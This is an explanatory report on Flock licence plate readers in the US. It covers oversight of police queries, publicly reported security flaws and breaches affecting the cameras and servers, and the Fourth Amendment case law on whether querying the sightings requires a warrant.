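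Another option is for someone outside the police department to review its audits. In Austin, Texas, the department audited its plate reader programme every quarter, and the city's auditor reviewed those audits. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) found that the audits were generally accurate but that some data was missing or late.

### Approval before a query

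All of these checks happen after an officer has seen the sightings. Requiring a second officer's approval or a warrant could stop a search made for personal reasons before it runs.

Having a second officer approve each search is the easier option. The known searches by Phoenix police averaged about 70 a day, so a supervisor who spent two minutes on each would need a little over two hours a day. Asking what crime the plate was connected to would probably deter many personal searches. But busy colleagues may approve searches without reading the requests, and few officers would refuse their own chief.

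A warrant is a stronger check because the judge doesn't work for the police, and the officer has to swear to the facts. EFF wants police to get one before looking up a particular vehicle's past movements. Based on its analysis of millions of queries, it argues that police have come to use the network for "virtually any whim" because they don't need a warrant.

Judges couldn't review queries at the current volume. If each of the 11.4 million queries that Maass described took a judge ten minutes to review, the work would occupy about 1,900 judges full-time for six months. If judges had to review every query, police would have to run far fewer, which would protect privacy but could slow investigations.

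The software would also have to enforce any warrant rule. If it only asked for a warrant number, an officer could invent one, just as officers have invented reasons for searches. The court would have to confirm the warrant before the system released any sightings. Police would still need a way to bypass this check in emergencies such as kidnappings, and somebody would have to review each bypass afterwards.

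## Security weaknesses in the cameras and servers

Audit logs only help catch misuse by people who log in under their own names. Since early 2025, researchers and hackers have reached Flock's cameras, video and records without an account, and malware has stolen account holders' passwords. A stolen police login can expose much of the national network, far more than the one stretch of road that a camera flaw usually exposes.

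### Flaws in the cameras

In early 2025, Jon Gaines, an independent security researcher, told Flock about flaws in its plate readers and gunshot sensors. He and Benn Jordan worked on second-hand devices, according to Ban the Cams' *AI Surveillance* (2025). By November, Gaines had compiled more than 50 findings in a white paper, according to *Has Flock Been Hacked?* (van Pelt, 2026), an article on the Have I Been Flocked site.

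The published flaws include:

- Built-in credentials. Flock left secret keys in the code of its camera apps, where anyone who takes the software apart can read them. NVD's *CVE-2025-59405 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes one of these keys.
- Debugging access. Anyone who can reach a camera can turn on a connection meant for engineers and install their own software, according to Privacy Guides' *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras* (2025).
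- Exposed ports. The same article says a malicious USB device can run commands on the camera.
- A missing login. The app that handles the camera feed on three Flock models accepts administrative commands without checking who sent them, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59403 Detail*.

Official severity ratings vary widely between the flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the unencrypted storage of code on the plate readers 2 out of 10. The missing login scores 9.8, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025). Flock has written of addressing "low-severity vulnerabilities", but that description does not fit the missing login.

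Flock issued its first public notice, *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), in May. In November, Flock Safety (2025) responded to the white paper by saying that exploiting the flaws would require physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". It told customers they didn't need to do anything.

### Is physical access a real obstacle?

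Requiring physical access protects a camera unattended beside a public road much less than it protects a server in a locked room. People around the country are already tearing these cameras down, and an attacker can pick whichever of the 120,000 is easiest to reach. The inside knowledge an attacker needs is also easier to get once researchers have published their findings.

The reply also doesn't fit the missing login well. The National Vulnerability Database lists that flaw as exploitable over a network without a password, so an attacker who got onto a camera's network wouldn't need to open its case. This doesn't prove that anyone on the internet could reach the cameras, because a mobile network may block incoming connections.

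Flock's argument is stronger about how much data a thief could get. Each camera holds only its own pictures, so a thief would have to take cameras down one at a time to build a record of anyone's movements.

In September 2026, Cox reported in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026) that hackers had pulled down a Flock camera and copied nearly everything on it. The group, which calls itself stegan0gram, found an encryption key in an unencrypted part of the camera's storage. According to Constantin in *Why just destroy them* (2026), the key unlocked another part that held much of the camera's video and still images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted.

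Hackers who stole a Flock camera could read 27,321 silent video clips, each one or two seconds long, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). The article's full headline also mentions 1.6 million images, which is the number the camera had generated according to its logs, not the number the hackers recovered.

Flock said in 2025 that images stay on a camera only briefly after it uploads them. The camera's logs cover about 21 days and record 50,200 vehicles, or roughly 2,400 a day. If the camera saved one clip per vehicle, the 27,321 clips on it would represent more than 11 days of traffic. A fault may partly explain why the camera hadn't deleted them, since the logs also contain over 27,000 errors from attempts to save pictures when the storage was full.

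The hackers gave the files to the nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets, which published them. *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials* (Lee, 2026) examines the files. The camera ran Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017 and stopped supporting in 2021. Its listed security updates dated from June 2018, although Flock built this version of the software in June 2025, a month after the company's first security notice.

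Lee also found a built-in key to one of Flock's live servers, and reasoned that someone could probably use it to get the login details of any Flock camera. This may be the most serious device finding, because it would let somebody with one stolen camera impersonate others. Lee didn't test it, since connecting to Flock's servers that way would be illegal.

Flock responded that it had received no report through its disclosure process. A former Secret Service cybercrime expert said the theft didn't appear to have compromised Flock's wider cloud network (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive*).

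### What Flock has repaired

Flock paid the security firm Bishop Fox to attack its systems between January and March 2026, with full access to its source code. *Flock Security Testing 2026*, by Flock's chief information security officer (Castaldo, 2026), reports that the testers found 36 issues and that Flock had fixed 24 by September, including both critical issues and all seven high-severity ones. Castaldo says Bishop Fox confirmed these repairs.

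Castaldo's breakdown doesn't quite match these totals. It covers 28 issues, of which 25 are fixed. The eight it leaves out may have been too minor to rate. Customers can read the full report, but the public summary doesn't describe the critical flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether those flaws overlap with Gaines's findings.

Flock's most relevant repair has been to add Secure Boot to its older plate readers. Each time a camera starts, every stage of its software checks the digital signature of the next, so altered software shouldn't run. Castaldo says this fixes the flaw that let thieves read pictures stored on the device. Flock announced the repair about a year and a half after Gaines reported his findings.

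The stolen camera ran software from June 2025, which probably predates the repair. But Secure Boot doesn't itself encrypt pictures, and how well it protects them from thieves will also depend on whether Flock still stores the encryption key on the camera.

Flock will keep Android 8.1 on its first-generation Falcons. Castaldo argues that Flock doesn't need to replace the hardware because its engineers write their own security patches. That can work, and a company can add individual fixes without changing the date, so the 2018 date Lee found doesn't prove that every flaw discovered since then remains unpatched. But Bishop Fox listed the old system as a medium-severity issue.

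### Video feeds open to anyone

In December 2025, Jordan and Gaines found Condor camera feeds that could be viewed without physical access to the cameras. They found many of them with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. According to 404 Media, at least 60 cameras were streaming without a password, and their administrator panels were also open. A visitor could download 30 days of video, read log files, run diagnostics and change the cameras' settings.

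A 404 Media reporter checked this by standing under a Condor in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself live on his phone. His colleagues watched the same feed from hundreds of miles away. Jordan said he was most affected by the feed of a playground, where he could see unattended children.

Flock blamed a misconfiguration affecting a limited number of devices and said it had fixed the problem. That cause is believable, and "limited" is fair, since the 60 cameras left open to strangers were about 1 in 220 of the 13,231 Condors in service that month. But outsiders found the exposed cameras with a public search engine, and Flock could have found them the same way.

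### Logs, keys and code on the servers

In November 2025, a security researcher found that anyone could read Flock's server logs without logging in. Flock closed the gap in December, according to *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (Mazurov, 2026).

Joshua Michael downloaded Flock's device records the same month, using a login key that Flock had left exposed, according to Kresak (2026) in *Flock’s Enforcer Moves To Scrub Map Exposing Its 300,000-Device Network*. The records show where devices are and don't track cars, but they are still sensitive for Flock because they could help someone avoid or destroy its cameras.

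Flock's login pages have also revealed internal material. In August 2026, WIRED examined code and prompts from them for OS Investigate, an unreleased police tool. Reading this material wasn't a break-in, because websites have to send some code to every visitor's browser, but Flock didn't need to send it before visitors logged in. 404 Media reported that Flock had earlier exposed its training material for overseas labellers.

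### Stolen and shared logins

Someone who steals a police officer's password may be able to log in to Flock without exploiting any flaw in its software. The usual defence is multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from the officer's phone. Flock offered this but confirmed to Congress in October 2025 that it didn't require it.

Wyden (2025) and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock. According to their letter, congressional staff found stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts in a public tool run by the security firm Hudson Rock. Infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers, had collected them. Jordan had also given the lawmakers a screenshot of a Russian-language crime forum where Flock accounts appeared to be for sale. 404 Media's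 *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* also reports finding Flock credentials in data stolen by infostealers.

Flock said that about 3% of its law enforcement customers didn't use multi-factor authentication, according to TechCrunch's *Lawmakers say stolen police logins are exposing Flock surveillance cameras to hackers* (2025). With 5,000 agencies, that is about 150. If each of the 35 stolen accounts had a 3% chance of lacking multi-factor authentication, the chance that at least one lacked it would be about 66% (1 − 0.97³⁵). The real chance could be higher, since people whose passwords get stolen may be less careful than average, or lower if they had already changed those passwords.

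Agencies share data widely, so an intruder who gets into one unprotected account at an agency in the national network can look up cars in towns that protect their own accounts properly. A careful police department can only fix this by sharing with fewer agencies.

The letter also objects to the kind of protection Flock offered. A code sent by text message can be intercepted, or a fake login page can trick an officer into typing it in. Flock didn't natively support the stronger methods that federal agencies must use, which resist such attacks.

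The lawmakers also cite the Palos Heights detective whose login a federal drug agent used for immigration queries. The detective confirmed members of his task force commonly used his account. His department turned on multi-factor authentication only after a 404 Media reporter identified the password sharing. Wyden and Krishnamoorthi argue that requiring it would have forced the detective to approve each login from a new computer. A detective willing to share his password could still share the code, but doing so would be less convenient and harder to excuse.

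None of this shows that a criminal has used a stolen login to look up a driver. To find out, Flock could check the 35 accounts for logins from unfamiliar places. For the device flaws, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded in November 2025 a proof of concept (a demonstration) for one of the exposed keys, but no known attacks (GCVE, 2025). The clearest criminal case so far is stegan0gram's theft of the camera.

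### How Flock treats researchers

Flock said in November 2025 that it had been in contact with Gaines throughout his work and had registered his findings in the public vulnerability system. But in a passage of his report that van Pelt quotes, Gaines wrote that nine months after he first contacted the company, it still hadn't confirmed whether it had fixed any of the flaws or planned to.

The company has since been more hostile. According to van Pelt in *Trust Me, Bro*, its security chief wrote that somebody had reported findings in March 2025 after "acquiring a device through illegal, unauthorized means". Van Pelt takes this person to be Gaines. Because Flock leases its devices, one on the second-hand market may well have left the company's control without permission, but that doesn't mean the researcher who bought it stole it.

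In August 2026, Flock announced new ways to report vulnerabilities, according to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. The next month it had a dispute with Michael over a public map he had made from his copy of the device records. A day after the map appeared, the brand-protection firm Doppel filed a trademark complaint to have it removed. Bot Mutiny's *Flock Surveillance Map by Researcher Shows About 300,000 Devices, Draws Takedown Bid* (2026) describes the complainant as a company claiming to act for Flock.

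Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'* that the site was offline by 29 September, though the Internet Archive had kept a copy. The map's total of over 170,000 cameras was probably too high, because the underlying file included planned and retired devices. The trademark complaint was about the use of Flock's name, so it did not correct the count.

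### Has Flock ever had a data breach?

In a January 2026 passage quoted by van Pelt, Flock wrote that its cloud infrastructure had never been compromised and that no attacker had ever reached or taken customer data.

Flock's claim about the cloud is easier to defend. Nobody has publicly shown that an intruder broke into the database of sightings, and Castaldo repeated in September that attackers had never reached the cloud through a stolen camera. But outsiders could read server logs without a login, and Michael downloaded device records with an exposed key. In both cases Flock had lost control of internal data, though it can call these exposures rather than compromises.

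The claim about customer data depends heavily on how "breach" is defined. As van Pelt points out, a breach normally includes any unauthorised access to data, or its accidental disclosure, even if no attacker was involved. The open Condor feeds were a breach by that standard. But many state notification laws apply only to listed types of personal information, such as Social Security numbers, so Flock may not have had a legal duty to notify anyone.

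Flock's standard contract, as van Pelt quotes it, excludes "the underlying raw Footage" from customer data. Under that definition, a stranger could download a month of video from a police camera without accessing any customer data. But Cedar Rapids, Iowa, told researchers that its contract does count footage as customer data. One of the exposed feeds there showed a man being loaded into an ambulance, so under the city's contract, Flock had left customer data open to the public.

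The hackers who took the camera in 2026 obtained thousands of clips of passing vehicles. Flock's January statement is no longer true unless the company doesn't count that footage as customer data.

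## Whether police need a warrant to query the records

An officer with a valid login can usually query Flock's records without a warrant, which is a judge's permission to look for evidence. The Fourth Amendment prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures", so police generally need a warrant if looking up a driver's past movements legally counts as a search. If it doesn't, the amendment doesn't apply, and only other laws and department policy limit whom an officer can look up.

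Most judges who have considered the question have ruled that these queries aren't searches. But in June 2026 the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of someone's phone location data, and federal trial judges have since disagreed about what that means for plate readers. Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, ruled in October that a deputy should have had a warrant to look up a month of a driver's sightings. Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected her reasoning in November.

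### From a phone booth to a phone's location

Until 1967, the Supreme Court mostly decided whether police had conducted a search by asking whether they had physically intruded on somebody's property. That changed with *Katz v. United States*, in which FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a microphone on the outside of a public phone booth. The Court ruled that this was a search, although no agent had entered the booth. Courts now also ask whether the person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

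In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court applied this test to driving. Officers had hidden a radio beeper in a container of chloroform and used it to follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this wasn't a search, because a driver on public roads shows everyone where he is going. It added that different rules might apply if police ever developed "dragnet type law enforcement practices."

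*United States v. Jones* (2012) came closer to that. Police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. The Court ruled against them because attaching the device was a trespass. That reasoning doesn't help drivers who object to Flock, since its cameras never touch a car. But five justices, in two opinions, said that tracking a car for that long violates its driver's reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads.

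Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory. It holds that observations can add up to a search even if none of them is a search alone. One sighting of a car near a hospital reveals little, but a sighting there every Tuesday for a month suggests that someone is having treatment. It is hard to decide how many observations amount to a search. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in *Jones* that four weeks of tracking was surely a search, but didn't say at what point it became one.

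In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the idea to phones. Investigators looking into a string of robberies had obtained 12,898 location points for Timothy Carpenter's phone without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records is a search, but did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is one. The seven-day figure came from an order to one of Carpenter's two phone companies, which produced only two days of records, while the other produced 127 days.

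The Court reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices, and that the records let police trace anyone's past movements, even if they hadn't suspected that person beforehand. But the justices said they weren't questioning conventional tools "such as security cameras", according to a summary on JD Supra, and Flock relies on that exception.

The appeals court decision closest to a Flock case is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), which concerned a programme that used planes to photograph about 90% of Baltimore for up to 12 hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, and the planes didn't fly at night, but analysts could trace a dot backwards and forwards from a crime and use other records to identify the person. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three neighbouring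 states, ruled by eight votes to seven that police conducted a search when they accessed this data.

### Two hours of phone data

The latest decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The case began with the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on every phone near the building around the time of the crime. Google first gave them an hour of anonymous data on 19 users. Police picked nine of those users, and Google supplied two hours of their movements inside and outside the area. Police then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

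The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court on 29 June 2026, rejected any exemption for short periods. She reasoned that police could pick any two hours from a record of all a person's movements, so their power was just as sweeping even if they took only a little of it. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

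The vote was six to three, but only five justices accepted Kagan's reasoning. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result because he considered the data Chatrie's own property. Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

### The argument for a warrant

Opponents of warrantless queries use these decisions to argue as follows:

1. Drivers reasonably expect that police won't compile a record of their movements over weeks, even on public roads.
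2. Flock's network gives police such a record.
3. An officer who queries the record intrudes on that expectation, whoever owns the cameras.
4. The query is therefore a search, and police generally need a warrant for a search.

Defenders of the cameras have an objection to each step.

### "Everyone can see a licence plate"

The law requires drivers to display their plates so that police and others can read them. Under *Knotts*, drivers also have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. An officer could stand at a junction and write down every passing plate, and that would not count as a search.

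Critics reply that drivers know their plates are visible but don't expect anyone to record every plate at thousands of junctions and keep the records for a month. Before plate readers, police couldn't have done this to everyone because it would have taken far too many officers. The five justices in *Jones* made a similar point about following one car for four weeks. Hill added that "Cell phones also move in public places", yet the Supreme Court protects their location data.

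*Chatrie* supports both sides. Kagan endorsed the reasoning in *Jones* and noted that it covered movements in public. But she also distinguished *Knotts* because the beeper in that case followed a car on public roads, while a phone goes indoors with its owner. Plate readers normally photograph cars on the road, so that part of *Knotts* still fits them well.

The objection is convincing for a single sighting but much weaker for a month of sightings, because *Jones* also involved a car on public roads. However, the Court decided *Jones* on the ground that police had trespassed by attaching a GPS tracker to the car, and it has never held that police need a warrant to watch a car on public roads without touching it.

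### "Fixed cameras catch only fragments"

A phone constantly reports its location, whereas a car appears in Flock's records only when it passes a camera. The difference is large:

| Records | Location points | Points per day |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's phone | 12,898 in 127 days | About 101 |
| Google's Location History, as in *Chatrie* | One every two minutes or so | About 720 |
| The two drivers who sued Norfolk | 475 and 325 in four months | About 4 and 3 |
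| The Oklahoma driver's car | Over 50 in a month | Under 2 |

Carpenter's phone produced 101 location points a day, so in half a day it produced as many as the Oklahoma driver's car did in a month. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* cites the daily figure to distinguish phone records from Flock's records.

Since *Chatrie*, critics can compare the roughly 50 sightings in the Oklahoma case with two hours of Google's data, which contain about 60 points. They can argue that if 60 points are enough for a search, 50 should be too.

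The spacing of location points matters as well as their number. Sixty points two minutes apart trace a whole trip, including where somebody stopped and for how long. Fifty sightings spread evenly over 30 days would be more than 14 hours apart, and would show that a car had been in certain places but little about what its driver did there.

Plate readers record each location more precisely than phone records do, though. Carpenter's phone records placed him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. A plate reader sighting places a car on a particular stretch of road and includes a photograph as evidence.

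The gaps also depend on the driver. If the commuter Rose and Hurley described passes 22 cameras on the way to work as well as on the way home, the cameras record 44 sightings a day, over 40% of the rate for Carpenter's phone.

*Chatrie* makes it harder to decide these cases by counting sightings. Kagan wrote that once the Fourth Amendment covers something, it makes no difference how much information police get or how revealing that information is. She also wrote that police must be able to tell in advance whether something is a search. An officer about to enter a plate doesn't know whether the system will return two sightings or 200.

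Defenders can reply that this rule makes sense only if the database deserves protection. Kagan's concern was that police could access all of a phone user's movements, in public and in private. Flock can't show an officer all of a person's movements, however many queries he runs. So the dispute is about whether a patchy record of where people drive is close enough to a complete record of where they go to deserve the same protection.

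That is the strongest point for the police, and it is stronger in rural Virginia than in a city that has tried to place its cameras so that drivers can't avoid them. It weakens as police install more cameras and combine the sightings with other records. In the Baltimore case, the planes recorded nothing at night, but the judges still ruled that the surveillance was a search because police could fill the gaps with other information.

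### "The police already own the pictures"

In the phone cases, the government relied on the third-party doctrine. Under this rule, which comes from two 1970s decisions, people generally lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. The Court refused to apply it to phone location records because people can hardly avoid creating them.

The doctrine fits plate readers poorly because drivers don't voluntarily give Flock anything, and police departments lease the cameras and own the records of sightings. But the objection in Carpenter and Chatrie was to police obtaining somebody else's records, whereas a department that queries its own cameras is looking at pictures it already has. Defenders of warrantless searches can therefore argue that if it was legal to take each picture, it should be legal to look at them later.

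The police lost in *Jones* even though they owned the GPS tracker, and they lost in the Baltimore case even though they had hired the company that flew the planes. The Baltimore court treated access to the stored data as the search.

Two policy groups argue that a city can't avoid the Fourth Amendment by outsourcing its cameras to Flock, because the company acts for the government. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* calls Flock the government's agent when it runs a city's network. AEI's *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* reaches a similar conclusion from Flock's government contracts and its use of public land. But nobody disputes that the amendment binds the police themselves, so the argument doesn't establish that a police query is a search.

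The third-party doctrine becomes relevant again when police query cameras belonging to a shop or a homeowner association, because they are then obtaining a private party's records. *Chatrie* probably helps the driver, since someone who drives past a shop's camera has shared even less than a phone user who agrees to let Google store his location.

Gorsuch's opinion is less helpful to drivers. He counted the phone data as Chatrie's property partly because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and a driver can't do any of that with a plate reader's record of their car. The majority also gave weight to people's use of Google's records as a personal journal. If one of the five justices in the majority thought plate readers were different, a driver would need Gorsuch's vote and might not get it.

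### "A warrant would stop ordinary police work"

A warrant requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability that police will find evidence of a crime. It must also specify what they may look for. A detective can meet both requirements when a witness to a robbery has read the getaway car's plate, because the detective can identify the car and explain why its sightings are likely to help.

The question is harder when police don't have a plate number. A detective might want records of every white pickup with a ladder rack that passed a camera near a burglary. Most of the owners will be innocent, so the request resembles a geofence warrant, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether geofence warrants are specific enough. In *Chatrie*, Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held the later steps of the warrant invalid because police chose whom to look at more closely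 without going back to a judge.

In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* when he ruled that "tower dumps", which collect data on every phone that connected to a mobile mast, are unconstitutional even with a warrant (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). If judges treated trait queries the same way, police might be barred from running them even with a warrant.

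Police could still act without a warrant in an emergency. Kagan wrote that *Chatrie* doesn't cast doubt on that exception, so officers looking for a kidnapped child wouldn't have to wait for a warrant.

A warrant rule might not cover hotlist alerts either. An alert can show police where a stolen car is now without revealing where it was last week. That is much closer to an officer recognising a wanted plate, and the mosaic theory gives little reason to object to it.

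### Rulings before *Chatrie*

In 2024, a state judge in Norfolk, Virginia, refused to let prosecutors use Flock data in a robbery case because police had no warrant. She compared the city's cameras to the GPS tracker in *Jones* and considered them a dragnet over the whole city. In October 2025, in *Commonwealth v. Church*, the Virginia Court of Appeals reversed a later Norfolk order that had excluded Flock evidence on similar grounds.

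Federal judges in Virginia also disagreed with her. In *United States v. Martin*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in Richmond refused to exclude Flock evidence.

Early in 2025, a federal judge let the two drivers' lawsuit against Norfolk, *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, proceed. He wrote that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represents the drivers. But after seeing the evidence, he ruled for the city on 27 January 2026. He found that the cameras recorded cars only at fixed points on public roads, so police couldn't track all of anyone's movements.

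Parsi criticised the decision in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, and the drivers have appealed to the Fourth Circuit. MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) notes that the appeals judges will have Supreme Court guidance that the trial judge lacked. *Chatrie* directly undermines any argument that police aren't conducting a search if they look at only a short period, but it does less to weaken the finding that Norfolk's cameras leave large gaps.

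On the day of the Norfolk ruling, Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, said that over 30 state and federal courts had found that fixed plate readers don't conduct searches, according to GlobeNewswire's *Federal Court in Norfolk, VA Upholds Constitutionality of License Plate Recognition Technology* (2026). All of those rulings came before *Chatrie*. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, Judge J. Philip Calabrese called the question "close and difficult".

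In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts's highest court ruled that police hadn't conducted a search when they tracked a suspected drug dealer with four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod. The court said that tracking someone with enough cameras in enough places would be a search, but didn't say how many cameras that would take.

Drivers can sometimes get plate scanner evidence excluded without relying on the Fourth Amendment. A state court in Oklahoma excluded such evidence in 2024. Tom Gann, a Republican legislator who welcomed the decision, argued that state law prohibited local governments from scanning every passing vehicle, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024). A ruling on that basis would not help drivers in states without such a law.

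### Four photographs in California

The first known ruling on Flock after *Chatrie* favoured the police. In *United States v. Riley*, officers investigating two kidnappings queried the cameras of Culver City and Carson, California, and got four photographs from each. In September 2026, a federal trial court held that this wasn't a search, as Stanford law professor Orin Kerr reported in Reason. The judge found that the photographs couldn't show the defendant's complete routes or reveal his political, religious or family ties.

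The facts favoured the police, who were investigating particular crimes in particular cities and learned little about the rest of the defendant's life. But the judge relied heavily on how little the queries returned, which is hard to reconcile with Kagan's statement that quantity doesn't matter. The ruling is easier to defend on the ground that the two cities' cameras couldn't have shown much more, however many queries police ran.

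### A California plate in Oklahoma

The facts in the Oklahoma case, *United States v. Kyle*, were much more favorable to the driver. In May 2026, Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's national database because it had a California plate. He found over 50 sightings from the previous month in several states.

Alaniz gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the query. According to Reason, he had not seen a violation when he entered them, but according to Smalley, an unsignalled lane change came before the query. He then stopped Kyle, queried Flock again and questioned her about her travels. He searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

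On 1 October, Hill ruled that Alaniz had conducted an unconstitutional search and that prosecutors couldn't use the drugs as evidence. She accepted that Flock's records are less detailed than a phone's, but objected that police could passively log everyone's whereabouts over a long period and use the information for any purpose. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes her calling the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance".

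Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Smalley that Hill's ruling was the first by a court to require a warrant for some plate reader queries. The 2024 Norfolk order came earlier, so it is more accurate to call Hill's ruling the first from a federal judge.

Whether the query was a search doesn't depend on Alaniz's reasons, though their weakness makes the ruling more appealing. An officer's suspicion matters to whether a search is reasonable, but the query's status as a search would be the same if he had been looking for a murderer. A higher court that accepted Hill's reasoning would therefore have to apply it to detectives with good reasons too.

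*US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that Flock expects a higher court to overturn the decision. The company said the ruling "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority", including recent rulings in Oklahoma. Flock is right about the weight of authority. The day after Hill ruled, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit claiming that San Jose's plate readers violate the state's constitution.

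### A snapshot in Alabama

The defendant in Lewis's court, whom prosecutors accuse of taking a minor across state lines for sex, relied on Hill's decision. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis refused to exclude the Flock evidence. Lewis wrote that a plate reader provides "a snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road, and that the system collects nothing until a driver passes a camera.

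Hill had warned that the network could grow until it resembled a fleet of drones watching a whole city. Lewis replied that a court "must rule on the facts as they are". That rule is sensible for most disputes, but the Supreme Court has been more willing to look ahead in surveillance cases. Flock already sells drones to police, and in *Carpenter* the Court repeated an earlier principle that judges should take account of more advanced systems already in use or in development.

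Lewis's stronger point is that a single sighting contains little information. But his description leaves out the query, which collects many sightings and puts them in order. The mosaic theory is about whether combining them makes a difference.

Of the three federal trial rulings since *Chatrie*, two favour the police and one favours the driver. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) argues that recent federal and state decisions indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. That prediction may prove correct, but the headline makes the trend sound more settled than it is.

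### Why a defendant can win the argument and lose the motion

A defendant who objects to a query usually files a motion to suppress, which asks the judge to exclude the evidence. Courts exclude evidence from illegal searches mainly to deter police from breaking the rules. Under the good-faith exception, they often allow the evidence if officers reasonably believed they were following the rules, because they see little to deter in those cases.

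The Supreme Court created the exception in *United States v. Leon* (1984) for officers who rely on a warrant that later turns out to be invalid. They lose its protection if they misled the judge, if the judge approved the request without scrutinizing it, or if the warrant was so obviously defective that no reasonable officer would have trusted it. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Court extended the exception to officers who follow binding appeals court decisions that a higher court later rejects.

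In Chatrie's case, the first judge found that the geofence warrant violated the Fourth Amendment but allowed the evidence because police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*. The Supreme Court has now sided with him on the main constitutional question, but his conviction may well stand.

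Alito put Chatrie's chances of excluding the evidence at "virtually zero" and complained that the Court had issued an advisory opinion. Kagan replied that the Fourth Circuit could reconsider good faith, and that courts may settle the constitutional question first to guide police in future. In September 2026, a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*. The court could still allow the evidence even if it agrees with them.

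In *United States v. Smith* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that geofence warrants were unconstitutional but upheld the convictions because police had acted in good faith.

Flock cases are somewhat different because there is usually no warrant to rely on. Prosecutors would have to show that police were following binding precedent. The many trial court rulings in Flock's favour don't bind other courts, so they shouldn't be enough. Prosecutors could argue that *Knotts* is enough, since it is a Supreme Court decision about cars on public roads. The argument would be strongest for queries made before June 2026, because police had less reason then to doubt that the queries were legal.

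A man appealing his conviction in North Texas argues that police violated his rights by tracking him with Flock cameras in a case involving five armed robberies (Jones and Freemon, 2026, *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*). In this case too, the judges could agree with him about the cameras and still uphold his conviction.

Civil lawsuits avoid this difficulty. The Norfolk drivers face no charges, so they have no evidence to exclude. They want the court to stop the city from using its cameras this way, so its officers' good faith wouldn't defeat their claim. That makes *Schmidt* a better test of the law than most criminal cases. A civil suit is also more relevant to a woman whose ex-husband looked up her car, since excluding evidence doesn't help someone who isn't being prosecuted.

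### What the appeals courts have to decide

Besides the Fourth Circuit, at least three federal appeals courts have plate reader cases. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Georgia and Florida, heard arguments on 29 July 2026. The Fifth Circuit heard a case in early October. Bilyk (2026) reported in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in* that a court in Chicago was also due to consider plate readers in Illinois. If prosecutors appeal Hill's ruling, the appeal will go to the Tenth Circuit.

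Judges must first decide whether to consider what a query returned or what the network could have returned. If they consider what it returned, as in *Riley*, police will win most cases involving a few photographs. If they consider what the network could have returned, they will need evidence about how many cameras police can query, where those cameras are and how long the network keeps sightings. They would then see a small town that shares its data nationally very differently from one that doesn't share its data.

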